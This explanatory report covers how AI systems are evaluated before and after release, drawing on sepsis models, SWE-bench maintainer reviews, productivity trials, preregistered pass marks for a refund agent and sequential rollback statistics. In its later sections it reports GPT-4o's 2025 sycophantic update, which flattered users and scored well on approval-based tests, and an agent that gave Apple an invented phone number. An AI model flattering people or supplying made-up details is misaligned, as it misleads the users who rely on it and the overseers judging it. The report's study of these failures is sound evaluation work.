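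Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the company trained it on the clinical definition Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Part of that gain may come from the definition, because the researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the new one.

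The new version's results still varied from site to site. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted. They left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores for such patients. The last column shows the share of cases caught if these patients count as missed.

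| Health system | AUC | Cut-off (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Caught, counting those as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, its staff would have received fewer alerts but missed more cases. The model did worse at the two sites that treat the most complex patients, who more often develop sepsis after admission. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Staff at the four sites would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

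A tool can also alter the evidence used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore turn a borderline patient into a confirmed case, and the alert then appears correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

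### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

In March 2026 METR reported how often the maintainers who decide what code goes into a software project would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

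Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted. It didn't tell them who had written which patch. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

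Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which means the tests were too weak. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A company that plans to use the code only once might not care about style, but one that has to maintain it for ten years will.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The 95 per cent interval around the 68 per cent acceptance rate runs from about 55 to 81, so a raw rate of 34 per cent could mean an adjusted rate from 42 to 62. METR's own intervals leave out this uncertainty. Dividing by 68 per cent also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the earlier formula for grader errors would give a true rate of 41 per cent instead of 50.

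METR also converted the results to time horizons, again at a 50 per cent success rate.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

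GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' decisions, partly because its code was less tidy. The time horizon estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. METR trusts the finding that the tests overstate time horizons, but not the exact figures or the trend.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults, and newer models may do better. The reviewers also lacked their usual automated checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

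The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. METR checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems low given that OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16 per cent of all the tasks in Verified. Both findings could be right, because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. One task in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent, and METR didn't pick the patches at random.

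Aggarwal and Hu put the upper limit on extra points from looser tests at 6.6 to 12. If the gains were that large and maintainers found every newly passing patch as acceptable as the human ones, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to between 12 and 18. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Models alone and people using them

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to decide what to mention and then recognise the useful part of the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford team gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o,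 Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

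In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of conversations. When they failed to, it was often because the user had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

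Standard tests didn't predict how well people would do when using the models. The researchers took questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly matched the real ones.

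The participants were acting out a scenario, and real patients know their own symptoms better. Newer models may also ask better questions. But a developer can't show either with an exam score.

Users with more training may get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students who used a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which details matter and which suggestions make sense.

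Professionals often ignore good advice from AI systems or follow only part of it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned half of 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, to receive comments on their notes from a language model. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

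The model improved clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged from the records, but had no clear effect on patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, and the uncertainty interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but failures were so rare that 9,691 patients were too few to establish whether there was one. A trial to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions might need more than 100,000 patients.

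### Whether coding tools save time

METR has also tested whether AI helps programmers in their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR then estimated the change in time:

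S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

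Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that the tools could help them little. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the tools missed much that the developers knew but had never written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up the output. The researchers said that beginners, or people starting a small new project, might well save time.

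*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects took part, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR still assigned tasks at random but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
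|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both of the later confidence intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the new data unreliable because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

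Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining 80 is about 6 per cent. For this reason METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, though it can't say by how much.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's impressions. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. Their median estimates were that it made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The value figure is lower partly because people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before. For comparison, an 18 per cent cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, and the favourable end of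 that interval gives only 1.6. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so both results could be accurate. But the developers in the first trial misjudged the effect by almost 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who knew about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

METR has also tried a cheaper method. It used a language model to analyze 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit and believes the real productivity gain is much smaller.

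### From faster coding to finished products

A company cares about the software it releases, and writing code is only one part of the work. If coding takes up a share f of a project and a tool makes it k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its original time. If coding is 40 per cent of the work and becomes twice as fast, the project takes 80 per cent of the time. If everything else then takes a tenth longer, because there is more code to check, it takes 86 per cent.

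*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent and the number of pull requests by 23 per cent. The number of tasks and projects that companies finished didn't change significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

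Academic research may have a similar bottleneck. Anthropic randomly gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). After six months they had started 14 per cent more projects than a control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. The trial also left out the researchers keenest on such tools, since they already had them.

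### When benchmarks do predict useful work

A developer's scores sometimes match outside results. Epic's own tests of its second sepsis model gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and an outside study found 0.82 to 0.92. The first version had failed a similar outside test. For the second, Epic adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model, so its own tests were closer to what hospitals wanted to know.

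Higher scores on coding benchmarks also seem to have reflected improvement in real use. Scores rose during 2025, and METR's returning developers went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it. Chen and Stratton likewise found that agents increased code output more than earlier, simpler assistants did. Those assistants raised the number of lines by 12 per cent, an effect that could be due to chance. A buyer who chose tools by benchmark score would have tended to get more useful ones, even if the scores greatly overstated the benefit.

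Ho and colleagues found a common factor across benchmarks that predicted models' time horizons well. But METR's time horizons are also based on test tasks, so the finding doesn't show how well the factor predicts results at work. GPT-5's fall in the maintainers' ranking suggests that the factor predicts results less well when people judge the output.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, describe 28 cases in education, medicine, software and law where a system did well on a benchmark but was less useful in practice. Because they collected only failures, their list can't be used to estimate how often scores mislead. It is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. In education, for instance, a tool often helps students finish an exercise without helping them remember the material, and a test taken with the tool's help doesn't measure what they remember.

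Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. An agent may fail a task because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because the evaluator has set a small computing budget. Someone using the agent at work would help it past the obstacle or pay for more computing time.

### Tests that come closer to real work

One response is to use real work as the test. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of long professional tasks for human experts to grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published results come from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades. This makes the test cheap to repeat for each new model, but it loses the experts' judgement. METR suspects that GDPval-AA, like SWE-bench, overstates how useful a model's output would be to the people who work with it.

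Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles and then study the record of what it did. In their first trial, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The coding was easy, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could deal with certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's reviewers.

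The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it lost track of a password it had already received. The researchers also found problems that a simple pass would not have shown. The agent had given Apple an invented phone number, and the app's sound switch did nothing. Apple approved the app despite these problems, so even a real-world standard of success can be a weak test.

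Such a trial can show that something is possible, so it is useful as an early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon flood the store with apps. But such a trial is much weaker evidence of reliability. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent.

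Repeating the trial would give a better estimate but would be expensive. The app experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. A hundred runs would cost about $100,000 and still leave a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way. Anthropic's attempt to have agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000 for a single run. Conditions also differ between runs, because websites change and later agents may find accounts of earlier attempts online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore don't recommend using these trials to rank models.

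An organisation with unusual requirements may find no existing test that fits. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model, with checks by experts, to assess 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against six criteria for government use. A suitable benchmark would have realistic tasks from public administration, link them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as success. None of the benchmarks met all six criteria. A public office that wants to know whether an agent can handle benefit claims will probably have to test the agent on the office's past claims, with its own staff using it, and repeat the test when the rules or the claimants change.

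## How to write success and failure conditions in advance

An organisation that tests an AI system on its own cases still has to decide which results are good enough to deploy it. If it decides after seeing the scores, the people who want the release can usually find a way to interpret them that supports it. It is safer to write the conditions first, in enough detail that someone outside the project could apply them and reach the same decision.

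### The procedure

1. State what the system is for and list the outcomes that would be unacceptable. The people who do the work now are a good source, because they know what goes wrong.
2. Choose a measure for each outcome. Write down what counts as an instance, what to divide the count by, and who or what grades it.
3. Fix a pass mark or limit for each measure, with the reason for it.
4. Fix the sample and the analysis: where the test cases come from, how many there are, how many attempts the system gets at each, how to calculate the interval, and how to count crashes, refusals and detected cheating.
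5. Name the action that follows each possible result and the person who takes it.
6. Set aside a test set that nobody developing the system can see.
7. Date the document and have someone outside the project approve it.
8. Run the test once and take the action that the document names.

Limits can conflict. AWS's customer guidance, *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, gives the example of privacy rules that make a system less accurate. It recommends mapping such conflicts, reconsidering the thresholds and recording the final ones with reasons. A team should do this before the test, because afterwards it is hard to tell whether a threshold was changed to resolve a conflict or lowered so that the system would pass.

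Developers also need data for adjusting prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the cases three ways. Evaluators use two to five cases for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. The guide describes tuning on the final cases as one of the most common and damaging mistakes. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of cases in each set matters more.

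An outside body can hold the final test cases. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### What fixing the conditions first prevents

A team that sees the results before committing to success conditions can move the pass mark, choose whichever metric came out best, or keep testing until the score looks good. None of this requires dishonesty. If a system scores 89 per cent against a target of 90, someone will point out that the target was arbitrary, and they may well be right.

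Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured the consequences of such freedom in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which an honest analysis would still report one 5 per cent of the time. The researcher in the simulation could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options, the researcher found a statistically significant effect 61 per cent of the time.

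Scientists' main remedy is preregistration. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan that states the hypothesis, main measure, sample and analysis. Some journals also offer registered reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results.

Positive results are much less common under these rules. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 later trials did. The change was strongly associated with registration, which came into use around 2000. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96 per cent of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with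 44 per cent of registered reports.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration. Routine heart care improved over the same decades, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. But the differences are so large that preregistration probably accounts for a good part of them.

A plan is much less useful if nobody checks it. For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. The trial researchers had reported outcomes properly for only nine. On average, they had added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing the change.

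The International Network's guide calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations too. It says evaluators should write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they get access to the model. This works well for an outside evaluator, but a company testing its own system can run the test privately in an afternoon, see the score and then "preregister" a pass mark just below it. That is hardly possible with a five-year drug trial. Unless someone else holds the test set, the date on the company's document is weak evidence that it chose the pass mark before seeing the score.

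### A specification for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to handle them. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. Wrong payments are a realistic worry. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model the university's researchers tested on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

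The retailer lists three unacceptable outcomes. The agent might pay a customer too much or pay someone who is entitled to nothing, which the specification calls a wrongful refund. It might refuse a customer who is entitled to a refund. It might send money to an account that didn't make the purchase. The payment software can block this last error, which is better than measuring how often it happens. The test then only has to confirm that the block works.

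An attempt succeeds if the agent pays the right amount, refuses when the customer is entitled to nothing, or hands over a case that company policy reserves for staff. Handing over an ordinary request counts as a failure, because otherwise the agent could score well by handing every case to staff.

Staff now get about 90 per cent of requests right, so the retailer requires the lower end of the agent's 95 per cent confidence interval to be at least 90 per cent. It will tolerate four wrongful refunds a day, or 1 in 500 requests, and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. The number of requests in the test determines whether any agent can meet that requirement. The last column of the table gives the chance that a good agent, with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, would pass.

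| Requests tested | Wrongful refunds allowed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No result is good enough | 0% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 12 | 99.8% |

By the rule of three, 1,000 requests with no wrongful refunds show only that the rate of wrongful refunds is below about 1 in 333. Showing that it is below 1 in 500 would take 1,500 requests with none, and the good agent would fail that test more often than not. The retailer therefore chooses to test 5,000 requests. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 500 would make ten wrongful refunds on average, and would have only a 3 per cent chance of making four or fewer.

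Testing the success rate alone would have required far fewer requests. With 1,000 requests, an agent that is right 94 per cent of the time would almost certainly pass.

| Part | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Test set | 5,000 requests drawn at random from the past year, one per customer, held by the audit team |
| Grading | Two members of staff work out the right outcome for each request without seeing the agent's decision, a third settles disagreements, and a program compares the results |
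| Analysis | One attempt per request; crashes and time-outs count as failures; no exclusions |
| Success condition | At least 4,541 requests right (90.8 per cent, which puts the lower end of the interval at 90) |
| Failure condition | Five or more wrongful refunds block the release, whatever the success rate |
| Decision | The head of audit applies both conditions; if either isn't met, staff keep handling requests |
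| Second attempt | A revised agent gets 5,000 fresh requests |

If the retailer has only 6,000 past requests with reliable records, it should keep 5,000 for the test and tune the agent on the other 1,000. This reverses the usual proportions, but the limit on wrongful refunds determines how many test requests the retailer needs.

Before the test, the retailer should apply the rules to some invented results. Suppose that, of 5,000 requests, one agent gets 4,900 right but makes 12 wrongful refunds, and another gets 4,600 right and makes 3. The rules reject the first and accept the second, although the second makes four times as many errors. If the managers find that absurd, because most of the extra errors are harmless to the company but annoying to customers, they have set the wrong limits. They can still change the limits without favoring any agent, because none has been tested yet.

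The specification also assumes that the agent acts alone. Princeton's researchers point out that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for a tool that assists a person but not for one that replaces them. If staff had to approve every payment first, the retailer could reasonably accept more wrongful proposals from the agent, provided it had tested how many staff catch.

### Releasing in stages

Past requests can't show how customers will behave once an agent decides their refunds. Some will try different wordings until one works and then share it. The retailer therefore releases the agent in stages. For two weeks the agent handles 5 per cent of requests, or 100 a day, and staff check every decision the next day. It then handles 25 per cent for two weeks, and finally all of them. In both of these later stages, staff check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day.

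The slow start limits the damage. Suppose the agent's wrongful-refund rate in real use is 1 in 100, five times the limit. It would make about one wrongful refund a day in the first stage and 20 a day when handling everything.

Some conditions can trigger an automatic rollback, which returns all requests to staff. A program can add up the refunds paid each hour and switch the agent off if the total exceeds three times the usual amount. This would stop a sudden failure or a successful scam within about an hour. It wouldn't detect a rise in small wrongful refunds, because nobody knows they are wrongful until staff check them.

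For those, the retailer needs a statistical trigger. The obvious rule is to switch the agent off whenever the rate of wrongful refunds among the day's 100 checked requests exceeds 1 in 500, but this works badly because a single wrongful refund would be enough. Even the good agent, with its rate of 1 in 2,000, would have a 78 per cent chance of triggering a rollback within 30 days.

### Why repeated checks need a correction

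Every extra look at the data increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a company compares complaints about a new system with complaints about the old one every week for five weeks, using all the data so far. It will withdraw the new system if the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the systems are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. This is lower than the 23 per cent for five independent tests because each look includes the earlier weeks' data. The chance rises to 19 per cent with ten looks and 25 per cent with twenty, and a company that never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

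Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Medical statisticians developed two standard versions for trials with a fixed number of looks. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same strict threshold at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts with an extremely strict threshold and loosens it at later looks. With five looks, both keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

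| Look | Level required by Pocock | Level required by O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | Below 0.001% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

O'Brien and Fleming's version suits a company that wants to show an improvement, because the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. Pocock's is usually better for detecting harm, because the company can stop a bad release at the first look.

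The retailer checks its agent every day for as long as the agent is in use, so it can't fix the number of looks. It can use a likelihood ratio instead, a method that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. After staff have checked n requests and found w wrongful refunds, the retailer calculates

L = (p₁/p₀)ʷ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ʷ

where p₀ is the limit of 1 in 500 and p₁ is a rate it would urgently want to detect, here 1 in 100. Each wrongful refund multiplies L by 5, and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.992. The retailer rolls back if L ever reaches 20. That happens, for example, with three wrongful refunds in the first 230 requests or five in the first 632.

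The figure of 20 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, since 1/20 is 5 per cent. If the agent's true rate is exactly p₀, the average value of L stays at 1 however many requests staff check, because

p₀ × (p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1

L can't be negative, so if it reached 20 more than one time in twenty, its average would be above 1. The retailer can therefore check every day, or after every request, and the total risk is still at most 5 per cent.

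For the good agent, the risk is about 0.04 per cent, compared with 78 per cent a month under the daily rule. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the test raises the alarm after about 440 checked requests on average, or four to five days. The agent would make about 90 wrongful refunds in that time if it handled every request, but only four or five in the first stage.

The test reacts slowly after a long good record. After 3,000 correct decisions, L is so small that it would take 17 wrongful refunds in a row to trigger a rollback. The retailer can prevent this by restarting the calculation each month. Each restart adds a new risk of a false alarm, but for the good agent the total risk is still only about 0.5 per cent a year.

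### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rollback can limit the damage when the tests before release missed a problem. That is roughly what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

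OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. Before a release, OpenAI scored the model on sets of test prompts, had experienced staff try it, ran safety evaluations, and then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups.

The test scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of the staff who tried it warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

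OpenAI had no rule for what to do with that warning. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI's published principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Managers therefore had to use their own judgement, and they gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few people's unease.

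The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The same ratings were also among the measures in its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with much the same proxy used to train the model and to decide whether to release it.

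The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but OpenAI did nearly all its monitoring after everyone had the update. A rollout over two weeks would have exposed far fewer people.

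OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from people's impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
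- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A sycophancy test with a limit set in advance might have stopped the update, although OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how far the update would have exceeded the limit. The promise to act on people's impressions is harder to turn into a rule. Testers probably have doubts about many releases that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. If any doubt could block a release, testers might be pressured to keep quiet.

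A company could instead specify in advance what happens when testers raise a concern. For example, if two testers independently record the same kind of concern, the company might delay the release until someone has written a test for it and compared the new version with the old one. In OpenAI's case, this might have taken a few days. The testers would only have needed to report that the tone had changed, and reading a few hundred replies side by side would probably then have revealed the sycophancy.

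### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest legal requirement to set conditions in advance. Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale or use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). The article gives no figures and doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. Providers choose their own metrics and thresholds, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A weak threshold could therefore satisfy the wording unless a regulator argues that it was inappropriate for the system's purpose.

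The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed it to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

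The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a narrower scheme already in use. A company that makes a medical device with AI in it normally needs new authorisation to make significant changes to the software. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company can include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan describes each intended change, how the company will develop, validate and introduce it, and what effect it may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For instance, the maker of a program that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras and release the new version only if it still catches at least 87 per cent of cases in a fresh test.

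Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4 per cent. In the FDA databases the team used, 83 per cent of the plans reported how the company would carry out and check its changes, and 72 per cent reported all four elements that the FDA recommends. Some plans may contain more than the public record shows. The team doesn't know why so few companies apply. A company may find it hard to predict its changes years ahead, or may not want to commit itself.

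The Australian government's AI standard covers the choice of metrics in more detail but leaves out pass marks. *Statement 12* requires agencies to choose suitable metrics and assess the trade-offs between them, such as whether missing a cyberattack would be worse than flagging a legitimate user as a threat. It warns that relying on a single metric can create false confidence. It also recommends, but does not require, that agencies review their metrics as the system develops and check that the metrics register failures correctly. An agency could follow all of this and still decide what score is good enough after seeing the results.

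In the United States, NIST published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff who run tests for developers, users or outside evaluators. It covers how to define the objective, run the benchmark and report the results. Researchers at Princeton wanted it to also call for repeated runs of each task and reports of the worst failures as well as the average. They cited aviation as a model, where a system's reliability targets depend on how serious its failure would be.

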